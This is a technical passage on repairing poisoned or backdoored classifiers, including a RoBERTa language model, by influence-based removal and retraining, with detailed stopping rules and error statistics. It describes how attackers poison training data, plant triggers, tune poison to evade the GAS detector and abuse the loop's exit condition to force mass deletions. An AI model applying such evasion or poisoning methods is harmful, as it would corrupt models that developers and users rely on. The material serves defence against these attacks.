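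$$v_i = \sum_{t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{\langle g_{i,t},\ \hat g_t\rangle}{\lVert g_{i,t}\rVert\,\lVert \hat g_t\rVert}.$$

The sum runs over checkpoints saved during training. $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the loss on training sample $i$, $\hat g_t$ is the gradient on the target paired with the attacker's label, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $b$ is the batch size. The fraction is close to 1 when training on the sample moves the parameters in the direction that strengthens the attacker's label. GAS put the added zeros at the top of the ranking. A variant, GAS-L, normalises each layer separately so that layers with large gradients don't dominate the comparison. In one of the networks tested, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's size.

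**The anomaly score.** An influence value means little by itself, since its scale depends on the model and the data. The loop therefore uses

$$s_i = \frac{v_i - m}{Q},$$

where $m$ is the median influence and $Q$ measures the spread. To find $Q$, list the absolute differences between all pairs of influence values in increasing order, take the one about a quarter of the way up the list, and multiply it by 2.2219. For normally distributed data, this factor makes $Q$ equal to the standard deviation. Unlike the mean and the standard deviation, $m$ and $Q$ stay reliable until about half the values are extreme, so a few poisoned samples cannot mask the others.

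Hammoudeh and Lowd found that the influence of clean samples is roughly normally distributed. On that assumption, a removal cut-off of 4 would delete about 3 of every 100,000 clean samples, a cut-off of 3 about 135, and a cut-off of 2 about 2,275. A higher cut-off therefore keeps more clean data, but it also deletes fewer poisoned samples per round, and each round requires a full training run even if it deletes too few to break the attack. In their text experiment, the cut-off started at 4 and fell by 0.5 after every round. In their speech experiment, it started at 3 and fell by 0.25 after every fourth round, so reaching 2 would take 16 rounds.

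Retraining starts from the same parameters $\theta_0$ as the original training, whether those were random or pre-trained. The new run must save checkpoints, because the next round uses them to compute its influence scores.

Removal and retraining repeat only until the model no longer assigns the attacker's label to the target, so the defender doesn't need to estimate how much poison there is. Some poison may remain in the data when the loop stops.

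### A three-round example

The numbers in this example are invented. A training set has 1,000 images labelled "speed limit". Twelve are poisoned images of stop signs with a white square, and the rest are clean. The target is another image of a stop sign with a white square, which a user has reported and the model classifies as "speed limit". The table tracks three of the poisoned images (A, B and C) and one unusual clean image (K).

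| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Score of A (poisoned) | 8.0 | deleted | deleted |
| Score of B (poisoned) | 3.4 | 4.6 | deleted |
| Score of C (poisoned) | 2.4 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Score of K (clean) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Poisoned images deleted | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Clean images deleted | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Poisoned images left | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| New model's label for the target | speed limit | speed limit | stop |

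Suppose that in round 1 the median influence is 0.010 and $Q$ is also 0.010. Image A has an influence of 0.090, so its score is (0.090 − 0.010) / 0.010, or 8.0. To catch C with the round 1 scores, a defender would need a cut-off of 2.4. That would also delete K, which scores higher than C, and about seven other clean images if the clean scores are normally distributed. By retraining and rescoring, the defender catches C in round 3 and loses only two clean images.

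The loop stops with one poisoned image still in the data. Recall is 11/12, or 92%, and precision is 11/13, or 85%. If the scores of B and C had stayed the same after each retraining, a lower cut-off could have achieved the same result in one round.

### Results on four attacks

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the loop on two backdoors and two targeted attacks:

- **Speech backdoor.** A burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes the model hear the next digit, for example "five" instead of "four". The training set had about 3,000 clean recordings and 21 to 28 poisoned ones.
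- **Image backdoor.** A changed pixel, four changed pixels or a faint noise pattern turns cars into dogs or planes into birds. The attackers poisoned 150 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.
- **Text poisoning.** Fifty poisoned film reviews among more than 67,000 clean samples make RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudge one chosen review.
- **Clean-label image poisoning.** Fifty of 25,000 images carry small changes that surround the target in the network's internal representation, so that the model gives it their label.

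In each trial they gave the loop one randomly selected target. The table gives the result with GAS first and with GAS-L second.

| Attack | Poison deleted | Clean data deleted | ASR on the chosen target, before | Clean accuracy before | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech backdoor | 98.4% / 98.1% | 0.07% / 0.17% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Image backdoor | 87.6% / 92.3% | 0.50% / 0.73% | 90.5% | 96.2% | −0.1 / −0.1 |
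| Text poisoning | 99.6% / 99.9% | 0.02% / 0.03% | 97.9% | 94.2% | +0.2 / +0.1 |
| Clean-label image poisoning | 65.1% / 58.6% | 0.02% / 0.03% | 77.9% | 87.1% | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Afterwards, the ASR on the chosen target was 0% in every case. The loop keeps deleting until the target's label changes, so this figure is not evidence that the method works. The evidence is how little clean data the loop deleted. With GAS, it deleted about 49 clean images for the image backdoor, 13 clean samples for the text attack and five clean images for the clean-label attack. Precision works out at roughly 73%, 79% and 87%, respectively. Deep k-NN, a filter designed for this clean-label attack, deleted 4.3% of the clean data in its developers' tests.

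For the backdoor attacks, Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested triggered inputs that the loop had not used. The ASR across all speech targets fell from 100% to 4.7% with GAS and 6.5% with GAS-L. For the image backdoor, it fell from 90.5% to 11.9% with GAS and 6.7% with GAS-L. In both cases, the variant that had deleted more of the poison left the lower ASR. The image classifiers also mislabel about 4% of ordinary test images, so 6.7% may be close to what oracle retraining would achieve. The 11.9% left by GAS is harder to explain this way, and a defender who tested only the reported target would not have noticed it.

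Recall on the clean-label attack was low partly because the loop stops once the target's label changes. For frogs that the attacker wanted labelled as deer, GAS had deleted only 18 of the 50 poison images (36%) when it stopped. This attack had succeeded in only 60% of the original trials. An attack this unreliable may also fail by chance in a particular retraining, and the loop would then stop even if the deletions had not fixed the model.

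It is unclear how much the repeated scoring contributed to these results. Hammoudeh and Lowd justify it by noting that influence estimates vary between training runs and that training behaves differently once the data has changed. But in one experiment they scored the samples only once, then worked down the ranking, doubling the number of deletions until the target's label changed. On the car-to-dog backdoor, this shortcut deleted slightly less clean data than the full loop. GAS ignores the size of gradients and uses statistics that resist masking, so it may benefit less from new scores than other methods do.

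### How much poison, and attackers who adapt

Hammoudeh and Lowd also varied the amount of poison, using more than 400 images at the highest level in the clean-label attack. They expect the method to weaken when there is very little poison or a lot of it. The search for a target needs at least as many poisoned samples as the rank it uses, so a search based on the tenth-highest score could miss an attack with five samples. Poison that makes up around 10% of the data is too common to count as an outlier. In a balanced ten-class dataset, that much poison in one class would be about half of the class, so the median and $Q$ could both fail if the defender computed them within that class.

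An attacker who knows about the loop can try to make the poison look less influential. In a backdoor experiment, the attacker used a copy of the model to choose the 150 images with the lowest estimated influence from 2,000 candidates. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 when every poisoned sample ranks above every clean one. For GAS, it fell only from 0.997 to between 0.925 and 0.940, even though the attacker knew the random initial parameters.

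The experimenters also gave the clean-label attack a second objective, minimising the poison's GAS score as well as misclassifying the target. GAS's AUPRC fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Computing GAS during the attack takes a lot of memory, so they had to weaken the attack, which alone lowered its success rate from 77.9% to 64.3%. Adding a small weight on evasion lowered it to 63.1%, and a weight ten times larger lowered it to 4.8%. Evasion conflicts with success because the poison has to influence the target to work. An attacker with more memory might still find a better compromise.

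The loop corrected the target in all four class pairs and never deleted more than 0.18% of the clean data. But in three of the pairs it deleted only 17% to 36% of the poison. For frogs labelled as deer, about 33 of the 40 poisoned images stayed in the training set.

An attacker can also exploit the loop's exit condition. In the image backdoor, the trigger makes the model label a car as a dog. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger on a picture of a dog. The model correctly answers "dog", but the poisoned samples strongly influence that answer. If the defender mistakes this picture for a target, the loop deletes data until the model's answer becomes wrong. In a test of this attack, the loop deleted far more clean data than usual, and clean accuracy fell by up to 21%. Hammoudeh and Lowd estimate that the search would make this mistake 5% to 20% of the time, depending on the trigger. A person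 can prevent this by checking the target's true label before the first deletion. Hammoudeh and Lowd also suggest limiting the total number of deletions.

### Deleting by training loss

A defender against indiscriminate poisoning has no target to start from. Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021), in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead use the probability $l_i$ that a trained model gives to each training sample's own label. The defender trains a model, sorts the samples by $l_i$, finds the point where the sorted values rise most steeply, deletes every sample below that point and retrains. Sorting by $l_i$ is equivalent to ranking by training loss, which for a classifier is usually $-\log l_i$. The defender repeats these steps until the result settles.

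Placing the cutoff at the steepest rise in the sorted $l_i$ values removes the need to guess the amount of poison. With a perfect model, mislabelled samples would have $l_i = 0$ and correctly labelled ones $l_i = 1$, so the sorted values would jump exactly at the boundary between the two groups. A model trained on poisoned data produces a gentler rise. After deletion, the next model has fewer false labels to fit, which should make the rise sharper and its position more accurate.

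Müller and colleagues describe rescoring the whole dataset in each round, apparently including the samples they deleted earlier. A clean sample deleted by mistake can then return if the improved model predicts its label. This would limit the build-up of errors, which Algorithm 4 cannot do because it never restores a sample.

One experiment used two rounds of removal and retraining on seven small datasets, each with 100 to 300 training samples, and a network with a single hidden layer of ten units. The attacker gave samples wrong labels and then moved the inputs to where they did the most damage. With 10% poison, average accuracy rose from 89% to 94% after removal and retraining, compared with about 96% for models trained on clean data.

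The paper reports average false positive and false negative rates of about 0.02 each. These must be shares of the whole dataset, because the paper also gives 0.09 for both rates when the defender deletes 10% of the samples at random. Since 10% of the data was poison, missing 2.2% of the dataset means missing 22% of the poison. Average recall was therefore about 78%, not the 98% that the reported rate might suggest, and precision was about 83%. On handwritten ones and sevens, recall was 87% and accuracy rose from 86% to 97%. On a collection of spam emails, recall was about 45% and accuracy rose from 81% to 84%.

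On unpoisoned data, the loop still deleted 1.9% of the samples on average, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point. That loss is small, but the datasets were small and simple. Müller and colleagues expect worse performance when some classes are much larger than others.

This loop assumes that poisoned samples have a high loss, whereas GAS was developed because backdoor samples often have a low one. The losses differ because clean data contradicts false labels but not a trigger. In the one-weight model, the probability of the false label is 98% with 500 poisoned samples and 92% with 100, and falls to 27% only when about five are left. A loss-based loop would therefore not flag the backdoor samples until almost all of them had been removed, and would delete difficult clean images in the meantime. Müller and colleagues tested only indiscriminate attacks, so their results don't support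 using the loop against backdoors.

### Clearing the innocent samples first

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) searches in the opposite direction. It treats every training sample as suspect and clears groups of samples until only the poison remains. Like Algorithm 4, it starts from one misclassified input $x_a$ and the wrong label $y_a$ the model gives it.

1. Describe each suspect by a gradient that estimates how the model's last layer would change if it forgot that sample.
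2. Divide the suspects into two clusters with $k$-means.
3. Make a copy of the original model forget one cluster. To do this, fine-tune it to give every class equal probability on that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
4. If the copy's loss on $(x_a, y_a)$ is no higher than the original model's, clear the cluster. Otherwise test the other one.
5. Divide the remaining suspects again, and stop when neither cluster can go.

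The test in step 4 works because removing clean samples raises the share of poison, which makes the model more confident in the attacker's label. Removing the poison has the opposite effect. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the original loss was 0.09, which corresponds to a 91% probability for the attacker's label. Forgetting a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), and forgetting a poisoned one raised it to 6.91 (0.1%).

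Shan and colleagues use fine-tuning instead of a full training run for each test. Every test compares against the original model trained on all the data, so the method never rescores samples on a cleaner model. Repetition helps because each division has fewer clean samples to separate from the poison. The method took an average of 3.2 iterations for BadNets on CIFAR-10, and 10.7 for a clean-label targeted attack because its poison lay between clusters of clean images.

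Errors that build up in this loop also lower recall, whereas in Algorithm 4 they mainly remove clean data. If the method clears a poisoned sample by mistake, it never examines that sample again and so never deletes it. Clearing a clean sample keeps it in the training set, so extra iterations lose no clean data.

*Poison Forensics* had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8% across nine combinations of attack and dataset. Against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, its precision was 99.7% and its recall 96.8%, far above Delta-Influence's figures in the comparison by Li, Li and colleagues. That comparison did not include *Poison Forensics*, and test conditions clearly affect the results. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures had a precision of 95.3% in Shan and colleagues' tests, with 10% of the images poisoned, but only 3.6% in Li, Li and colleagues' tests, with 1% poisoned.

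Shan and colleagues measured precision, recall and running time, but they didn't measure the ASR after retraining without the flagged samples. For a backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, training without the poisoned samples their method had missed lowered the ASR by only 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of random poisoned samples lowered it by 1.02%. The missed samples contributed little to the attack, so retraining without the flagged ones would probably have worked.

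The first iteration can also show whether poisoning caused the error. If forgetting either cluster weakens the wrong answer, the method treats the error as an ordinary mistake and stops. In tests on ordinary errors and on inputs altered to fool an unpoisoned model, it never attributed an error to poisoning. The other two loops lack this check. Algorithm 4 deletes samples until the answer changes, and the loss-based loop deletes some samples even from clean data.

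Attackers who tried to blend the poison with clean data, or to split it into separate groups, lowered the search's precision and recall by only a few points and often ruined their own attack. Shan and colleagues are more concerned about an attacker who designs a misclassification so that the search wrongly identifies an innocent data supplier as the source of the poison. They do not test this attack, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

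## When to stop

Stopping the removal and retraining loop too early leaves the attack in the model, and running it too long deletes clean data for nothing. A team needs one rule that ends the loop when the repair seems to have worked and another that ends it after a set number of rounds or deletions. Reaching that limit is no evidence that the attack is gone, but without it the loop would keep deleting data if the success test never passed.

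### Testing for the attack

A developer who has the trigger can stamp it on test images, measure the attack success rate (ASR), and stop once the ASR falls below a chosen threshold. Li, Li and colleagues, for example, used a 5% threshold for the average ASR over three training runs.

Whether 5% is strict or lenient depends on the reference rate $p_0$, the ASR of a model trained without the poison. A CIFAR-100 classifier that is 72% accurate and spreads its errors evenly gives any particular wrong label to about 0.3% of images. An ASR of 4% would pass the test even though the trigger makes the attacker's label 13 times as common. But if the attacker wants cats labelled as dogs, and a clean model already mistakes 8% of cats for dogs, no amount of deletion will reliably bring the ASR below 5%. The useful quantity is therefore the excess over the reference rate, $\text{ASR} - p_0$.

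In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiment with frogs, airplanes and handwritten zeros, models trained without the mislabelled zeros had to classify every handwritten digit as a frog or an airplane, and their error rate on digits was 47.5%, close to chance. Even perfect deletion would therefore leave a measured attack success rate of about one half, and a loop that removes samples and retrains until the rate falls below 5% would never stop.

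An experimenter can measure $p_0$ by oracle retraining. A developer can approximate it by stamping images with a harmless pattern, the same size as the trigger and in the same place, and counting how often the repaired model gives the attacker's label. Unstamped images are a weaker comparison because any patch hides part of the picture, which can itself cause errors. The harmless pattern must look unlike the trigger, or it may partly activate the backdoor.

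Algorithm 4's exit condition needs only one affected input and its true label, but stopping there can leave the attack working on other inputs, and the predicted label may change by chance in a single training run. When several targets of the same attack are known, Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest averaging the influence scores over all of them and stopping once the model classifies every target correctly.

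### Stopping when the detector finds nothing

A detector with an absolute cut-off can end the loop without any attack test. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, proposed a rule of this kind for training on data that contains arbitrary outliers. Sever resembles spectral signatures, but it uses gradients instead of features. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on sample $i$ after training, and $\bar g$ the average over all remaining samples. Each round then works as follows:

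1. Train the model on the remaining samples.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the gradients vary most, and give each sample the score $\tau_i = \big((g_i - \bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$.
3. If the sum of the scores is at most a fixed limit, stop and return the model.
4. Otherwise draw a cut-off at random between zero and the highest score, delete every sample at or above it, and return to step 1.

Outliers can pull the model away from its proper parameters only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which would cause high variance along $v$. Low variance therefore means the average gradient on the suspect data is close to what clean data would give. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters at which the average gradient on clean data is nearly zero. The error grows with the square root of the poisoned share and does not depend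 on the number of parameters.

This guarantee concerns ordinary performance and does not rule out a backdoor. A backdoored network can fit clean data well, in which case its average gradient on clean data is also close to zero. The guarantee also requires that clean gradients don't vary too widely and that the limit in step 3 matches their variation. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real data often has a few directions of high variance. If the limit were set too low for such data, Sever would keep deleting clean samples.

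With other detectors, a round with no flagged samples can be even less informative. If the detector scores the poisoned samples as normal and flags nothing, the loop stops in the first round with the attack intact. If the detector always flags something, such as the top 5% of samples in every round, the loop never stops.

### Stopping when the training loss levels off

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) studies models that predict a number instead of a class, such as the dose of warfarin, a blood thinner for which both too much and too little are dangerous. Its method, iTrim, repeatedly runs an older method, Trim, which requires a guess $\hat\varepsilon$ at the ratio of poisoned to clean samples. Given $n$ samples, Trim fits a model to a random subset of size $n/(1+\hat\varepsilon)$. It then selects the same number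 of samples with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats these two steps until the result settles.

Developers often choose a setting such as $\hat\varepsilon$ on held-out data, but here the held-out data may be poisoned as well. iTrim uses the training loss instead:

1. Choose a maximum ratio $\varepsilon_{\max}$ and spread $r$ candidate values evenly from 0 to $\varepsilon_{\max}$.
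2. Run Trim with each candidate, train a model on the samples it keeps, and record the training loss $L_j$.
3. Select the first candidate for which $|L_j - L_{j-1}| < t$.
4. Run Trim again with that candidate and return the cleaned data.

While poison remains, each increase in $\hat\varepsilon$ removes samples with very large errors, and the loss drops steeply. Once the poison is gone, further increases remove clean samples, and the loss hardly changes. The following invented example has 1,000 clean and 40 poisoned samples, with $t = 0.001$.

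| Candidate $\hat\varepsilon$ | Samples deleted | Training loss | Change from previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0300 | – |
| 0.02 | 20 | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| 0.04 | 40 | 0.0020 | 0.0130 |
| 0.06 | 59 | 0.0017 | 0.0003 |

The bend is at 0.04, the true ratio, but the rule can detect it only from the next value, so it selects 0.06 and deletes about 19 clean samples along with the 40 poisoned ones. On data without poison, the first step would usually meet the stopping condition, so iTrim would delete about 20 clean samples. With a finer grid, iTrim deletes fewer clean samples in both cases but requires more training runs.

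If $t$ is too large, the rule stops on the steep part of the curve and leaves poison behind. If it is too small, every candidate below the maximum may fail to qualify, and iTrim then deletes as much as Trim would with a guess of $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Müller and colleagues scaled all inputs and outputs to lie between 0 and 1, found that values of $t$ from 0.0001 to 0.05 performed comparably on 26 datasets, and chose 0.001. In the warfarin data, 2% poison raised the median error of seven models from 8.49 to 11.07, and iTrim reduced it to 8.51.

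The bend in the training loss appears only if the model cannot fit both the poison and the clean data. Müller and colleagues also tested an attack that places its samples in extreme corners of the input space, where little real data conflicts with them. With 10% of this poison, a neural network's test error rose only from 0.051 to 0.055, because the network could fit both kinds of sample. Such poison does little harm in regression, but a backdoor works even when it doesn't conflict with the clean data. The training loss of a backdoored network may therefore show no bend when the last poisoned sample is removed.

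### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds, $T$. In *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, Shen and Sanghavi (2018) alternate between selecting the fixed share $\alpha$ of samples with the lowest loss and training on them. They select from the full dataset each time, so a clean sample left out in one round can return in the next, and the number of samples left out does not grow with $T$.

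Their analysis shows how many rounds might be enough. For a linear model whose training data has false outputs but unaltered inputs, let $e_t$ be the distance between the model's parameters and the true ones after $t$ rounds. If $\alpha$ is below the clean share of the data, then under their conditions

$$e_{t+1} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_t + b ,$$

where $b$ depends on the noise in the clean data. Treating $b$ as constant and applying this $T$ times gives $e_T \le e_0/2^T + 2b$. Seven rounds shrink the first term to less than 1% of its starting value, and after that more rounds achieve almost nothing because the noise term remains.

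Extra rounds cannot compensate for a bad choice of $\alpha$. If 10% of 10,000 samples are poisoned and the defender keeps 95%, at most 9,000 of the 9,500 kept samples can be clean, so at least 500 poisoned samples remain in every round.

The amount of training in each round matters too. In four examples, including a CIFAR-10 backdoor with 250 poisoned images, Shen and Sanghavi found that models were more accurate on clean samples than on bad ones, especially in the early passes through the data. But Hammoudeh and Lowd say that models learn poison faster than clean data. A defender who ranks samples by loss would need to check which the model learns faster under the attack at hand.

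Sever's experiments show what can go wrong when $T$, the number of rounds, is too small. Diakonikolas and colleagues replaced their algorithm's stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds and deleted a fixed share of the data in each, based on the true amount of poison. They trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 Enron emails, with 3% poison and two rounds of deletion. Test error was at most 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks, compared with 3% without poison. For the other six it was substantially higher, reaching 13.5%. With three rounds, it was at most 7.4% for all six.

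The two-round loop failed because the first model classified some poisoned emails according to their false labels, which hid them by giving them zero loss and zero gradient. After Sever deleted other poisoned emails, the next model no longer predicted the false labels of the hidden ones, so they received high scores. Completing two rounds did not show that these six attacks needed another, so a fixed number of rounds works better as an upper limit than as a sign of success.

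### Limits on deletions and lost accuracy

A cap on deletions limits the damage to the model if the loop of removing samples and retraining goes wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest capping either the number of deleted samples or the change in loss on held-out data, over the whole procedure or for each target separately. When the loop reaches the cap, a person examines the target and the most influential samples.

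The cap is a proposed defence against the attacker who provokes deletions with a triggered picture of a dog. The table compares those deletions with the ones for real targets, which were triggered pictures of cars. The training set had 9,850 clean and 150 poisoned images. Each cell gives the GAS result first and the GAS-L result second.

| Trigger | Picture given to the loop | Poison deleted | Clean data deleted | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
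|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | Car (real target) | 47.2% / 48.2% | 0% / 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| One pixel | Dog (provoked) | 94.0% / 89.0% | 45.8% / 44.9% | −14.8 / −15.4 |
| Four pixels | Car (real target) | 67.6% / 69.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Four pixels | Dog (provoked) | 99.3% / 99.7% | 51.3% / 37.0% | −20.9 / −9.5 |
| Noise pattern | Car (real target) | 67.9% / 69.4% | 0% / 0% | −0.1 / −0.1 |
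| Noise pattern | Dog (provoked) | 98.6% / 99.2% | 34.4% / 28.3% | −11.8 / −6.2 |

The real repairs deleted about 70 to 105 images, and the provoked ones at least 2,900. A cap of 5% of the data, or 500 images, would have allowed every real repair and stopped every provoked one early.

With a less precise detector, the same cap would block some successful repairs. To remove the frequency trigger from CIFAR-10, Delta-Influence deleted about 3,760 images, or 7.5% of the data. A reasonable cap is the largest plausible number of poisoned samples divided by the precision the developer expects. For 500 poisoned images and 13% precision, the cap would be about 3,850 images.

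Attackers may also try to use up the cap by adding decoys that the detector will flag before it flags the real poison. This gains them little if reaching the cap triggers human review, but a great deal if the team then releases the latest model. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest that the loop could instead delete only the samples with sufficiently anomalous influence and end without correcting the target, or that a developer who understands the attack could add a rule that corrects the affected outputs without deleting anything.

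Checking a cap on lost accuracy requires a large clean test set. For a model with 93% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.8 points with 1,000 test images and 0.26 points with 10,000, so 1,000 images are too few to check a cap of one point. The developer should also check each class separately, because if one of ten equally common classes loses 20 points, overall accuracy falls by only two.

Deleting some of the poisoned samples can temporarily make the model worse, because others that were previously harmless (Sever's hidden outliers) begin to distort it. A fall in accuracy after one round may therefore justify another round rather than a stop. Before deciding, a reviewer can check whether high-scoring samples remain.

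### How certain a measured success rate is

An ASR measured on a limited number of test inputs is only an estimate. If the attack works on 3 of 100 triggered images, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.6% to 8.5%. At a true rate of 8.5%, a developer would see three or fewer successes about 2.5% of the time. Three successes in 100 are therefore not good evidence that the true ASR is below 5%.

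Even a result of zero needs a reasonable number of tests behind it. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no successes in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below $\tau$, the developer needs

$$(1-\tau)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\tau)} .$$

This gives 59 tests for $\tau = 5\%$ and 299 for $\tau = 1\%$. The tests must be independent, so ten crops of each of six photographs do not count as 60 independent tests.

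Repeated testing adds to the problem. Suppose deletion is achieving nothing and the true ASR stays at 8%, while the developer stops as soon as 5 or fewer of 100 triggered images succeed. In any one round, the probability of stopping wrongly is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}\,0.08^k\,0.92^{100-k} \approx 0.18 .$$

If each test has a 0.18 probability of wrongly passing a model, the probability that at least one of five independent tests does so is $1 - 0.82^5$, or about 0.63. If the developer uses the same 100 images each time, the results will tend to be correlated, and the probability is likely to lie between 0.18 and 0.63. The loop selects the first model that passes, so it tends to select one with a lucky measurement.

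One remedy is to require the upper confidence bound, not the measured rate, to be below the threshold. The table shows the largest number of successful attacks a developer can accept and still claim with 95% confidence that the ASR is below 5%.

| Test inputs | Most successes allowed | Chance of accepting a model with a true ASR of 8% | Chance of accepting a model with a true ASR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
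| 59 | 0 | 0.7% | 55% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2% | 74% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.03% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 38 | below 0.01% | above 99.9% |

With 100 inputs, the chance of wrongly accepting the 8% model falls from 18% to 0.2% per test, or about 1% over five tests. But the stricter rule also rejects a well-repaired model about a quarter of the time, and each rejection leads to another round of deletions. More test inputs reduce both errors, and there is little reason to stop at 100 because triggered images are usually easy to make.

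The developer can account for repeated testing by dividing the permitted error among the tests. With at most five rounds and a total error of 5%, each round's test gets 1%, and the number of trials required without a success rises from 59 to 90.

The other remedy is a final test set that nobody has used during the loop. Under the original rule, the model with an 8% ASR has a 63% chance of passing at least one of five rounds. Its chance of then passing the same test on 100 fresh images is $0.63 \times 0.18$, or about 11%. If the final test allows only one successful attack in 100, the chance falls to about 0.15%. If the model fails and the developer goes back to deleting samples, the next final test needs new images, because reusing the old ones would make them part of the loop.

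### Single targets and training seeds

More test images make the estimate for one trained model more precise, but they don't show what would happen if the developer trained again. Suppose one in five training runs on the cleaned data relearns the backdoor. The chance of getting three runs in a row without the backdoor is then $0.8^3$, or about 51%, and the developer would need 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the developer releases the exact model it tested, that model's attack success rate (ASR) matters most. Variation between runs becomes important if the developer plans to train on the cleaned data again, for example in a monthly update.

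Li, Li and colleagues tested Witches' Brew, which has a single target, and averaged the results of three runs. The average success rate could be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so a result below 5% means the attack failed all three times. An attack that works in 63% of such runs would still fail three times in a row 5% of the time.

The developer can reduce this uncertainty by retraining on the cleaned data with new random seeds. If an attack that is still present succeeds with probability $q$ in each run, the probability that it fails in all $k$ runs is $(1-q)^k$. To bring this below 5%, the developer needs two runs for $q = 0.9$, four for $q = 0.6$ and seven for $q = 0.38$. The last two values match the success rates of the clean-label attack that makes frogs look like deer in Hammoudeh and Lowd's standard and adaptive experiments, respectively. Published rates average over different targets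 and sets of poison, but one set may work almost always or almost never. The developer can get a better estimate of $q$ by retraining several times on the original poisoned data.

Some inputs are hard to classify even without an attack. In an experiment on unpoisoned two-class data, Hammoudeh and Lowd deliberately chose test images that models misclassified in 10% to 20% of training runs. They trained 20 models on each reduced dataset to measure the effect of deleting influential samples. At a 15% error rate, five models trained without poison would all classify such an image correctly only 44% of the time. The developer should therefore compare the target with similar inputs that nobody attacked, just as the attack success rate needs a reference rate.

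A released model that labels the reported photograph correctly still needs further checks, because in use a camera will take a new picture of the same stop sign each time. Several new photographs of the sign, in different light and from different angles, are a better test than the original.

### When the trigger is unknown

A developer without the trigger may still have examples of it in the deleted samples. The new model has not trained on them, so they can serve as test inputs. If the poison is dirty-label, the share of flagged samples to which the new model gives their old label contains information about the ASR. Let $\pi$ be the precision of the flagged set and $a$ the model's accuracy on the clean samples in it. Then

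$$\text{share with the old label} = \pi \times \text{ASR} + (1-\pi)\,a .$$

With 90% precision and 91% accuracy, this share is 9% if the backdoor is gone and 99% if it always works, so the two cases are easy to tell apart. With the 13.3% precision that Delta-Influence had on the frequency trigger, the shares are 79% and 92%, and an error of five points in $a$ would shift the estimated ASR by 33 points. Flagged clean samples are often unusual, so $a$ may well be that far from the accuracy on ordinary images. It is better to test only on flagged samples that a person has picked out as plainly mislabelled, though some of these may be ordinary labelling mistakes. The method doesn't work for clean-label poison, where the old label is correct.

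Reconstructing the trigger is another option. For image classifiers, the usual approach is to search for a small pattern that makes the model give one particular label to images of many other classes. This can mislead in several ways:

- A search can find some pattern that pushes even a clean model towards a label. The developer should therefore run the same search on a model trained on other data and compare the results.
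- The search may find a pattern that works on the poisoned model but differs from the attacker's trigger. If the repair stops that pattern from working, the ASR appears to be near zero while the real trigger still works.
- A search for a small patch can miss a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Hammoudeh and Lowd also note that the reconstruction methods they cite apply only to images, so they are no help with a text or speech model.

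A low attack success rate on a reconstructed trigger is weaker evidence that the backdoor is gone than a low rate on the real trigger. The developer can test more than one reconstruction, including new ones from the repaired model, but a new pattern that works does not prove that the original backdoor survived.

Stored inputs from normal use may contain the real trigger. The developer can run the old and new models on them and look for cases where only the old model gives the suspected label. Some of these will be ordinary disagreements, which also occur between two clean models. A person can check the rest for a shared feature and, if they find one, use it to build a proper attack test.

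If none of this produces a test, the developer can still report how many samples they deleted, whether the detector flags any more samples, and how clean accuracy changed. None of these results shows that a backdoor is gone, so the repair report should describe the attack as untested.

### A written stopping rule

A team could use the following rule for a backdoor with a known trigger. Its numbers are based on a tolerated attack success rate (ASR) of 5% and a reference rate of at most 1%. For other rates, the team would recalculate how many successes to permit.

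1. **Before the first deletion.** A person confirms the true label of every reported input. The team writes down the trigger, the tolerated ASR, the reference rate and the limits in step 5.
2. **Test sets.** Prepare 200 triggered inputs for use during the loop and 1,000 others for the final test. None comes from the training data or belongs to the attacker's chosen class. Nobody runs a model on the final set before step 4.
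3. **After each round.** Test the new model on the 200 inputs. If more than four succeed, start another round. If four or fewer succeed, go to step 4.
4. **Final test.** Train two more models on the same cleaned data with new seeds. Accept the repair only if each of the three models has at most 38 successes on the 1,000 inputs, and release one of these three models. If any model fails, go to step 6.
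5. **Limits.** Go to step 6 after five rounds without a pass, or as soon as the next batch would take total deletions above the cap. Do the same if accuracy falls by more than one point overall or five points in any class, measured on at least 1,000 clean inputs per class.
6. **Review.** Do not release the latest model. A person examines the reported inputs and the highest-scoring samples, and decides whether to change the detector, raise a limit or repair the model another way. Any new attempt needs a new final test set.

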